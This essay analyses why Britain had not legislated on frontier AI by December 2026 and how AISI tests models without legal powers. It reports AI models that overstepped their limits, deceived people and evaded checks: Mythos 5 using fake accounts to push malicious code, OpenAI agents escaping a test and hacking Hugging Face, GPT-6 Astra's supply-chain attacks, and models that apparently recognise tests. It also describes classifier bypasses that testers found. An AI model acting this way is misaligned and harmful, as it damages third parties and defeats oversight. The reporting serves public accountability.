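Jonathan Reynolds, Business Secretary in Andy Burnham's Labour government, told BBC television on 6 December 2026 that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. His main worry was that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" built by foreign developers (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

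Most developers are American or Chinese, and Britain cannot stop them training a model in their own countries. If a British law cost a company more than its British sales were worth, or delayed a launch by months, the company could release the model elsewhere first. British hospitals, banks and the people who defend British computer networks would then be using older tools than their foreign counterparts, while attackers abroad could use the newest models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds made a similar argument, saying that a law to slow AI down could deprive Britain of the technology it needed to deal with the risks.

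Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. This differs from the loss Reynolds described, because a company could keep selling its models in Britain and only stop showing them to AISI in advance. The company would lose almost nothing by doing so.

Money probably mattered too, though ministers mentioned it less often. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Labour may have delayed its promised law partly for fear of losing American investment. They quote Kyle saying that he was dealing with companies that outspent "our entire British state" on innovation. He said ministers should approach these companies with humility and the kind of statecraft they normally reserved for other countries.

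Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It already does this for cars and medicines, wherever they are made. Reynolds is right that Britain has no practical way to limit what a company trains in California. But it can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, and a company that dislikes those conditions has to decide whether access to the British market is worth complying with them.

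The company's decision whether to leave would depend on what Britain required. Matthias Holweg of Oxford's business school argued in the University of Oxford responses that companies prefer to follow one global standard, so Britain's decision was irrelevant to most of them. If he is right, a British law that copied rules already in force in California or the European Union would give companies little reason to leave, but would also add little safety. A law that required much more would do more good if companies complied, but they would be more likely to leave.

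Compulsory testing by AISI would add a real burden, though perhaps a tolerable one. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, told the Lords on 4 June 2026 that the Trump administration had that week ordered developers to submit new frontier models for review (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A company that has already prepared a model for one government to examine can prepare it for another with fairly little extra work. Still, Reynolds and Byrne are both making predictions, because Britain has never made companies decide whether to accept such a condition.

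The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for independent testing before release to become an established part of AI development, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. According to Business Quarter, she also compared world spending on AI, more than £2 trillion a year, with AISI's annual budget of £80 million. The government disagrees with her less about whether testing is desirable than about who should require it. Burnham wants an international agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, which he hopes to advance when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He has not ruled out introducing protections before those talks finish.

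An international agreement would remove much of Reynolds's objection, since a company could not escape the rules by launching elsewhere. But other countries without leading developers can make the same argument. If they all wait for a common agreement, the United States and China will decide how much safety everyone gets. The European Union legislated even though it also has few frontier developers, but its market is several times the size of Britain's and companies would find it harder to abandon.

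### Existing law already applies

According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Narayan claimed at Labour's party conference in autumn 2026 that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

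This is partly true, because copyright is a practical obstacle to training a frontier model in Britain. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it in copyright. A company that copied this text in Britain without permission would risk being sued, and buying licences for all of it would be slow and expensive.

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the case that Getty Images, a picture agency, brought against the developer Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

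Copyright also protects rights holders rather than the public. A developer that paid for every book it used could lawfully train a model able to help with biological weapons, and a developer that trained its model in the United States could sell it in Britain. Since nearly all frontier models come from abroad, a rule that discourages training in Britain does little to protect the British public from them.

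Narayan had made a broader and better argument in February, when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that data protection and equality law apply to AI as they do to any other technology. The government repeated in the June debate on Parallel Parliament that regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them, and it had written to 19 regulators in January to ask for their plans. This makes sense for most AI. A financial regulator already understands lending, so it can judge better than a new AI regulator whether a bank's software treats borrowers fairly.

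Existing law works less well for developers of general-purpose models, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology illustrated in 2024 with a hypothetical case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that unfairly rejects a well-qualified applicant because of biased data in a model built by a foreign company. The law would usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, although the firm had no realistic way to find the fault, and the foreign developer would probably escape liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* reports that a later government review reached similar early findings, and describes gaps in the law that make it hard to hold developers to account.

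Members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights pressed Narayan on the same weakness. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could stop the deployment of an AI system that posed serious risks. He cited the legal conditions on automated decisions about people, but said that elsewhere regulators mostly checked compliance after release. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked whether the government had finished the full analysis of gaps in the law that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen one that covered AI as a whole. Without such an analysis, ministers had a weak basis for saying that existing law was enough.

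### Waiting, or never acting alone

Some of the five reasons support planning for a law later, and others support giving up on a separate British one, so a minister who accepts all five still has to choose.

| Reason | What it supports | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little is understood | Waiting | Enough experience to choose workable duties |
| Early rules go out of date and discourage innovation | Waiting, or a flexible law | A regulator that can revise the details |
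| Cooperation brings access | Never compelling access | Proof that companies would cooperate under a law |
| Developers are abroad | Never legislating alone | Similar rules in the United States, or an international agreement |
| Existing law is enough | Never, if it is true | A study showing serious gaps |

Ministers' reasons have changed. Sunak, Donelan and the 2024 response mostly gave reasons that would weaken over time, and Donelan and the department said that a law would come. Reynolds's reason, that the developers are outside Britain, does not weaken as officials learn more about AI. A government that relies on his reason is closer to treating voluntary measures as a substitute for a British law, even if it still hopes for an international one.

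Ministers still speak as though they were only waiting. In a letter of 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the same month that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan also told Reuters that he would look at compulsory testing before deployment if it came to seem useful. That is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's view that compulsory testing would be counter-productive.

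Sunak's own reason has weakened since 2023. When he spoke, only one company had published a scaling policy and AISI did not exist. Legislators can now draw on twelve published frameworks, three years of government testing, and laws elsewhere. They can also study incidents, including those Breese lists in which AI agents from American companies reportedly carried out or attempted cyberattacks on public bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States.

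Understanding of the models themselves has improved less, because each new generation can do things that the last one could not. Developers still sometimes treat a model as dangerous because their tests cannot rule out that it is. It is therefore still fair to object to a law that fixes an acceptable level of risk or lists the safeguards that would achieve it. But a government can require developers to test their models, report serious incidents and let inspectors in without settling those questions. Ignorance was a debatable reason not to impose such requirements in 2023, and it is a poor one now.

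## What happened to the promised UK law?

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising a law on frontier AI, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced one. Ministers first planned a short bill on testing, then a wider one that would also deal with copyright, and then left AI out of their programme. The closest they have come is a clause, proposed in October 2026 for a cyber security bill, that could give the government powers over some developers.

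### A bill that nobody published

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" but gave no detail about what those companies would have to do. On 17 July 2024, in the first King's Speech after the election, King Charles read out the laws the government planned for the coming session of Parliament. On AI, he said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The government listed about forty bills to go with the speech. None was an AI bill, but Parliament ended up arguing about AI in the bills on data and cyber security.

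In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and to make AISI a statutory body independent of ministers.

The effect would have depended on which agreements he turned into law. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, so if Parliament had copied those commitments unchanged, companies would have had to publish a framework, but a weak one would have been enough. The testing agreement that companies made at Bletchley would have mattered more, because a developer could no longer have refused to show AISI a new model.

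Putting AISI on a statutory footing would have protected it from ministers more than it constrained companies. Ministers created the institute without an Act of Parliament and could close it without one. An Act could have secured its existence and independence while still leaving its access to models dependent on companies' consent. To change what developers had to do, the bill also needed to let AISI demand access to a model and penalise companies that refused.

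Kyle did not introduce a bill within the promised year. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed it to align with the new Trump administration. In June the paper reported that Kyle had dropped the short bill, which would have made companies hand over their models for AISI to test. He now wanted a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. That session was not due to begin until spring 2026, so the change delayed legislation by at least another year.

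Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, before he had written the bill. The technology bill she brought to Parliament that autumn was on cyber security. The King's Speech that opened the new session on 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, and the government did not introduce one that month, although some websites report that it did. MPs had begun to examine the cyber security bill in January. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government reintroduced it on 14 May.

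Officials apparently kept working on compulsory testing for a while, but The Guardian reported in September 2026 that this work lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister. No minister had announced that it was over. No minister had published a draft either, so outsiders cannot compare what Labour promised with what it was preparing to require.

### A new government and a missing department

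Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026, inherited the pledge, but the department that had been responsible for it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no longer exists. Its subjects now appear in the titles of two other departments, one for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and one for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. A taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports on AI directly to the prime minister.

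The move to the centre could make a law easier to pass, because AI policy no longer depends on a small department winning arguments with larger ones. But ministers still disagree, as Narayan and Reynolds do over compulsory testing. In early October, Breese described the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and even on which risks they should address.

Parliament was becoming less patient. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which examined weaknesses in legal protection from a system's design through to its use and later oversight. The committee wants a new AI safety law and an oversight body with real powers, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The law would cover the entire AI supply chain, including businesses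 that build on a frontier model as well as its developer, which is much wider than Labour's "handful of companies".

Two days later Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach. In his reply Narayan confirmed that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before. He had set out the government's position in an article for *The Times* instead, and he enclosed a copy.

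By 12 October ministers were willing to go a little further. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) accepted that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their technology. Most of the measures he announced concerned the state's own defences and required nothing of developers. Officials had used frontier AI in two trials to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and would extend that work. They were also planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm.

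One passage pointed towards new duties. The government was considering whether the cyber bill could address the risk of people losing control of AI systems, for instance by having organisations report near misses (incidents that could have caused harm but did not). The government tabled an amendment a week later.

### The clause in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that protect the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, water and health care. It extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), these organisations would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Some would also have to warn affected customers. The organisations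 mostly use AI rather than develop it, and before October the bill was not aimed at AI developers.

The amendment of 19 October would let the government find out how cyber security incidents involving AI happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation with industry would follow, as would secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under a power Parliament has already given them. The amendment would therefore give ministers such a power, but would not by itself oblige a developer to test anything, because the duties would come in the later rules.

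Those rules could be demanding. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. This reading is compatible with the government's milder description, since ministers were explaining how they intended to use the power and Smith how a future minister could use it.

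The clause could apply to a developer through its customers. Suppose a British water company runs part of its control room on an American model. Smith argues that the model and its developer could both come within the bill as a critical supplier, even if the model is open-weight, meaning that anybody can download it. But under the bill as introduced, a supplier is critical only if a regulator designates it, after judging that a failure at the supplier could disrupt an essential service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life.

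The bill would cover a model because of who depends on it, whereas frontier safety frameworks are based on what a model can do. A modest model that helps to balance the electricity grid could fall within the rules, while a much more dangerous one that could help someone make a pathogen might stay outside them if no essential service used it. The bill's test also applies late, since a water company can't depend on a model before its release. Ministers might be able to cover later models from a developer that a regulator had already designated, but that would be narrower than Kyle's plan to have AISI test new models in general.

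Smith accepts that the risks are real and that government has a role in reducing them. She objects partly to the procedure, because the government added the clause at the last stage when substantial amendments are possible. She expected the Lords debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. Her concern is reasonable, since the Commons normally gives Lords amendments a short debate, and MPs can approve or reject the later secondary legislation but cannot usually change it. A promise to consult industry does not make up for this, because it would give companies a say in the details that most of Parliament would not have.

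She also fears that the clause will slow British access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures support her concern less than she suggests. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must have caused its 7%, such as data protection rules or the companies' own commercial choices. The European Union has passed the most extensive AI law of any large market, and its figure is four percentage points higher. That difference is a fairly small drawback, and it may not all be due to the AI law.

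The bill is still before Parliament, and both Houses must agree on the same text before it can become law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December. In late November, Business Quarter and the prime minister's office both summarised the bill's main duties without mentioning AI developers, so it is uncertain whether the clause has survived in the form ministers tabled. Even if it has, developers will have no new duties until the government has consulted and written the rules.

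### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the fullest proposal for what a British law should do. Labour MPs, including the chair, Byrne, hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so ministers cannot dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Twelve days later, Burnham set out four principles for AI safety, which address only some of these gaps.

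| Gap | What Britain lacks | In Burnham's principles? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable harm | A public definition of how much risk is too much | No |
| Access to models | A legal power to examine them | No |
| Verification | Independent checks of companies' safety claims | Yes |
| Internal use, training and containment | Sufficient controls before release | Partly: people must be able to step in |
| Evidence before release | Proof of safety from the developer | Partly: developers should be open about what they know |
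| Incident reporting | A duty to report | Yes |
| Power to stop | A power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for steps nobody can undo, such as publishing weights | Partly: keep models from bad actors |
| Liability and redress | Adequate remedies for people harmed | No |
| Whistleblowers | Sufficient protection for staff who speak out | No |

The first gap is the most relevant to company safety policies, which let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide what risks society should accept. On that view, even an excellent policy, faithfully followed, would not be enough, because the company would have set the limit instead of the government.

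The committee praised AISI and the cooperation that had made its work possible. But it pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when "public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, British law would give AISI no way to prevent the release.

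Someone would need to have the power to stop a release, and the committee notes that AISI is not a regulator. If AISI were given that power, it could lose some of the companies' goodwill. A separate regulator would avoid this only if AISI withheld some of what it learned, and then the regulator might have to repeat the tests.

The committee listed five approaches that it thinks may have to work together:

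- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a system infringes
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

Each legal approach covers something the others miss. Targeted laws are clear but apply only to dangers that legislators already know about. A general duty could also cover new dangers, but developers would know less about what they had to do. British employers have had a general duty of this kind since 1974, to keep their workers reasonably safe. Criminal penalties may deter a fraudster but do nothing about an AI agent that escapes from a test. Rights and remedies mostly help people after they have been harmed. A convention could cover what developers do outside Britain.

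Its economic argument is weaker. It uses OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but only if people trust the technology enough to use it. The figure is the gain from adopting AI, taken from the top of the OECD's range. It does not show that regulation would increase adoption, and Britons have taken up chatbots quickly without a law to reassure them.

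Governments usually reply to a committee within two months, so ministers have until mid-January 2027. Burnham gave something like a first answer on 30 November, when senior MPs questioned him. AISI had just warned him in a letter that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* and said that the prime minister's principles echoed many of the committee's own.

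Burnham did not promise a frontier AI bill, but he intends to pursue the same aims by other means. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he is seeking a G20 agreement on AI, a "Manchester Compact". At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the cyber bill.

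### Why the law never came

Press reports have most often blamed the United States. Ministers wanted to stay close to Washington. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and that September the two countries signed a technology agreement that favoured pro-innovation AI policies. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that officials had been working with the American government and the companies to keep AISI's access to unreleased models. These public documents show how much Britain depended on American goodwill, but they don't show that Washington asked Britain to drop its bill. The evidence that ministers delayed the bill to please Trump is mainly what unnamed Labour sources told journalists.

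The copyright dispute is much better documented because it took place in Parliament. In the first half of 2025, the House of Lords repeatedly amended the government's data bill to make AI companies reveal which copyrighted works they had used, and the Commons repeatedly removed the amendments. The bill passed in June and required ministers to report on copyright and AI within nine months. Kyle turned to a wider AI bill the same month. The dispute therefore explains well why the AI bill grew and could not appear before 2026, but not why ministers could not have passed the testing requirement separately. They may have feared that peers would use any AI bill to reopen the dispute.

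The public record also shows that between July 2024 and the autumn of 2026, responsibility for the pledge passed from Kyle to Kendall and then to a new prime minister, who abolished their department. New ministers often want to review their predecessors' plans, and officials who expect a change of leadership have little reason to finish a difficult bill. This fits the Guardian's account of work lapsing at the end of Starmer's time in office, but the record does not show that these changes stopped the bill.

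The explanation that voluntary cooperation made a law unnecessary has plenty of documentary support, because ministers have said openly that the cooperation was working. But it explains the early delays poorly. Kyle praised the voluntary testing agreement in the same month that he promised to make it binding, so he plainly did not think its success removed the need for a law. The explanation fits late 2026 better, when Burnham was again asking companies to cooperate and Reynolds was warning of what a legal duty might cost.

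A shortage of parliamentary time explains little of what happened to the promised law. Narayan told MPs on 12 October that the government was considering what the cyber bill could do about AI, and ministers had a clause ready seven days later.

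## Can anyone check the companies' claims without legal powers?

A published policy informs outsiders only if they can tell whether it is true. In Britain, AISI, the government's testing institute, is the main body that tries to check. It has found flaws in models and safeguards, and developers have fixed some of them. But it can test unreleased models only when companies agree, and in September 2026 Anthropic released its most powerful model without letting AISI test it. Hired evaluators, whistleblowers and a planned industry standards body fill some of the gaps, though each has weaknesses.

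### How AISI tests a model

Companies agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 that governments should test their models before release, and AISI's access is based on that agreement. AISI has since made more specific arrangements with some developers, including Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains how the institute chooses and tests models. The institute focuses on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, judging this partly by the computing power used in training. It tests whether a model could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, act on its own in ways that limit human oversight, or manipulate people. It also tries to get past the model's safeguards.

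The depth of the testing depends on how long AISI has the model. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another week or two trying to draw more out of the model. The most thorough work takes several weeks and can include trials with human volunteers. A company that hands over a model ten days before launch will therefore get little more than the automated tests. AISI considers these too weak to support strong claims on their own.

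No law specifies what AISI must publish. In May 2024 it published results for several models without naming them, and it has since published reports on named models, often after their release. Its joint report with its American counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic launched the model. The two institutes' report on OpenAI's o1 came out about two weeks after that model's release. The reports helped outsiders judge products already on sale, but came too late to inform public debate about whether to release them.

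AISI tests models but doesn't pass or fail them. It wrote in 2024 that the science wasn't yet advanced enough for a test to certify that a system was safe. The developer decides whether to release a model, whatever the tests find.

AISI and Anthropic disagreed in public over the model Claude Mythos 5. In 2026 AISI gave it a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

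AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. One explanation was improved training, and the other was that the newer models could tell they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in ordinary use. The second explanation is plausible, because AISI had found in April that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments could identify the institute by name. Nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement, and Anthropic could act on whichever explanation it believed.

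### What the testing has achieved

AISI gained access to unreleased models slowly. It had started testing them by February 2024, but in April Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given it early access to their upcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its latest models without AISI testing them first. In May AISI described "real engagement" from the leading companies, but its only example was one unnamed model it had tested before release.

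The situation improved after that. Besides the two joint reports of late 2024, AISI examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 2025, and in 2026 it published cyber tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. More recently, according to Constantin, two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. Companies also report hacking scores in their own model cards, but readers have more reason to trust scores from a tester that doesn't sell the models.

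Some of this work has changed safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it tools and non-public details of their safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' own accounts. According to Anthropic, British and American government testers got harmful material past an early version of its classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the conversation, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. The testers also found a way to encode harmful exchanges so that the usual checks missed them, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of just blocking that trick. OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes.

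These gains are real, and they continued. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had strong reasons to fix such flaws, since attackers could have exploited them and embarrassed the companies, and fixing them was much less disruptive than delaying a launch. There is no public case of AISI persuading a developer to cancel a planned release. Such a case might never become public, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that AISI can't do this.

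### What happened in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations on 1 September 2026. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI released its Astra model the same week, and AISI tested it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had given access to similar organisations in the United States.

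The reason seems to have been the American government. Anthropic said it was working with Washington to widen access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request.

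Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the two reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nearly six weeks before the reversal. AISI could have completed its first two levels of testing in that time. The episode also showed that a company's goodwill may not be enough, because another government can ask the company to stop.

A British law would not necessarily have prevented this. Mythos 5.1 was not on offer in Britain, so a duty to test models before selling them to British customers might not have covered it. And if the American government had ordered the companies to withhold their models instead of asking, the companies would have faced contradictory legal demands. But under such a law, companies that agreed to an informal American request would have lost British customers for any model they wanted to sell in Britain.

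### Incidents and findings

Access is only part of the problem, because a test before release cannot reveal what goes wrong inside a company. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan in a House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (4 September 2026), what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

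Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about a series of incidents involving agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. All three had reported the incidents themselves, which is to their credit, but it means ministers were relying on the organisations responsible to come forward. A victim such as Hugging Face may notice a break-in and complain, but if an agent deceives its developer's staff or disables a safeguard on an internal system, there may be no outsider to report it. The lack of a duty to report incidents is one of the ten gaps that the Commons business committee identified in November.

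AISI can publish unfavourable findings about companies' models. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The model had then been on the market for more than three weeks. OpenAI could fix the problem, dispute the finding or do nothing, because no British authority had the power to require a response.

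Governments can also keep what they learn to themselves. The White House has a voluntary process for vetting models, but it would share the details only with selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Some secrecy is justified, but the public learns almost nothing from hearing that a model went through the process without knowing what the government tested or what result would have worried it.

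### Who else checks, and who pays them

| Check | Who pays | Who decides what it sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British taxpayers | The developer, sometimes under pressure from Washington | Can lose access |
| Hired evaluators | Usually the developer | The developer | Need the developer's business |
| Whistleblowers | Themselves, if they lose pay or shares | Nobody, but they know only what their job showed them | Hard for outsiders to confirm |
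| Planned standards body | Not announced, but probably its members | Its members, unless a law intervenes | Answers to the companies it tests |

Developers often hire outside evaluators to test a model before release, which creates a conflict of interest. An evaluator that delays a launch may not get the next contract, and the developer can hire a more agreeable one. Evaluators also often get limited access to the model, which can lead them to underestimate what it can do. AISI, however, chooses its own tests and takes no fee from developers, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* overstates the problem when it argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select.

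Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of America's National Security Agency, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that AI companies have paid evaluators for their services and also hired away their best people with higher pay. He wants companies to disclose what they pay and to fund evaluators through an independent grant-maker. The Federation of American Scientists would go further and have a federal clearinghouse assign each company an accredited auditor, paid from pooled fees. This is the better remedy, because disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it.

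In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and to letting them publish their findings without editorial control, apart from limited redactions of sensitive or legally privileged material. An evaluator with that access could check whether a company had followed its policy, which nobody can learn from testing the finished model. The companies would still choose whom to invite and could end the arrangement.

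Whistleblowers can give evidence without a company's invitation. On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee about the safety concerns that made them leave, and within the hour MPs put their evidence to representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later dropped this condition for keeping shares.

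Insiders can reveal things that no test would find, such as a manager overruling a safety team. But much of what they have said publicly is opinion. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports one witness's account of an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. MPs had no way to check the number, or even whether colleagues shared the view. Former employees' knowledge also soon goes out of date, and current employees risk their jobs by speaking. Whistleblowers are most useful when they can point to a document that an investigator can legally demand, and no investigator in Britain can demand documents about a frontier developer's safety work.

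The standards body began with an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He proposed an American-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises stockbrokers in the United States (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set one up themselves, without government oversight. They planned to do so by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

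A shared body could make companies' tests comparable and stop each from choosing the most lenient evaluator. But the Authority, which Hassabis chose as his example, works because of the law behind it. American brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, it can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency oversees it. Without such a law, a developer could leave a body that criticised its model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

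### Does voluntary access give better information?

Britain has never tried forcing AI companies to disclose information, but AISI's record offers some evidence on whether companies tell a voluntary partner more than they would tell an inspector with legal powers.

AISI has seen unpublished details of safeguards and attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems, which a narrow legal duty might not have covered. It depends on the companies' goodwill, but this has not stopped it from speaking out, as its reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra show. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model within a month of AISI's first report on the incident, but the White House request is a better explanation than retaliation, and the two organisations were publishing side by side again in October.

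AISI can download open-weight models whether or not the developer cooperates. In 2026 it tested two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. These tests suggest that a legal power to obtain a model would work fairly well for measuring dangerous abilities, while cooperation matters more for understanding how a company protects and monitors its systems.

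The main weakness of voluntary access is incomplete coverage. AISI lists no report devoted to a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although it may have tested some of their models without publishing the results. Without a report, outsiders can't tell whether AISI found nothing wrong, kept a finding private or never tested the model. The one refusal that became public in 2026 concerned Anthropic's most powerful model, which was the one the government most needed to know about.

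Developers seem less worried about compulsion than British ministers are. In September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require developers to admit outside evaluators, and Amodei also called for evaluators inside companies. The bill is not yet law, and developers may accept a duty more readily from their own government than from Britain's. But a company would be unlikely to ask for compulsory checks if it expected them to ruin its relations with evaluators.

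## How good are the published policies?

If outsiders could check every claim a developer made, they could tell whether it had followed its policy, but not whether the policy was good. Two detailed evaluations found the policies to be serious plans with large gaps. No company has both stated how much risk it will accept and shown that its safeguards would keep its models within that limit. Most companies could greatly improve their policies by copying from one another's.

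### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

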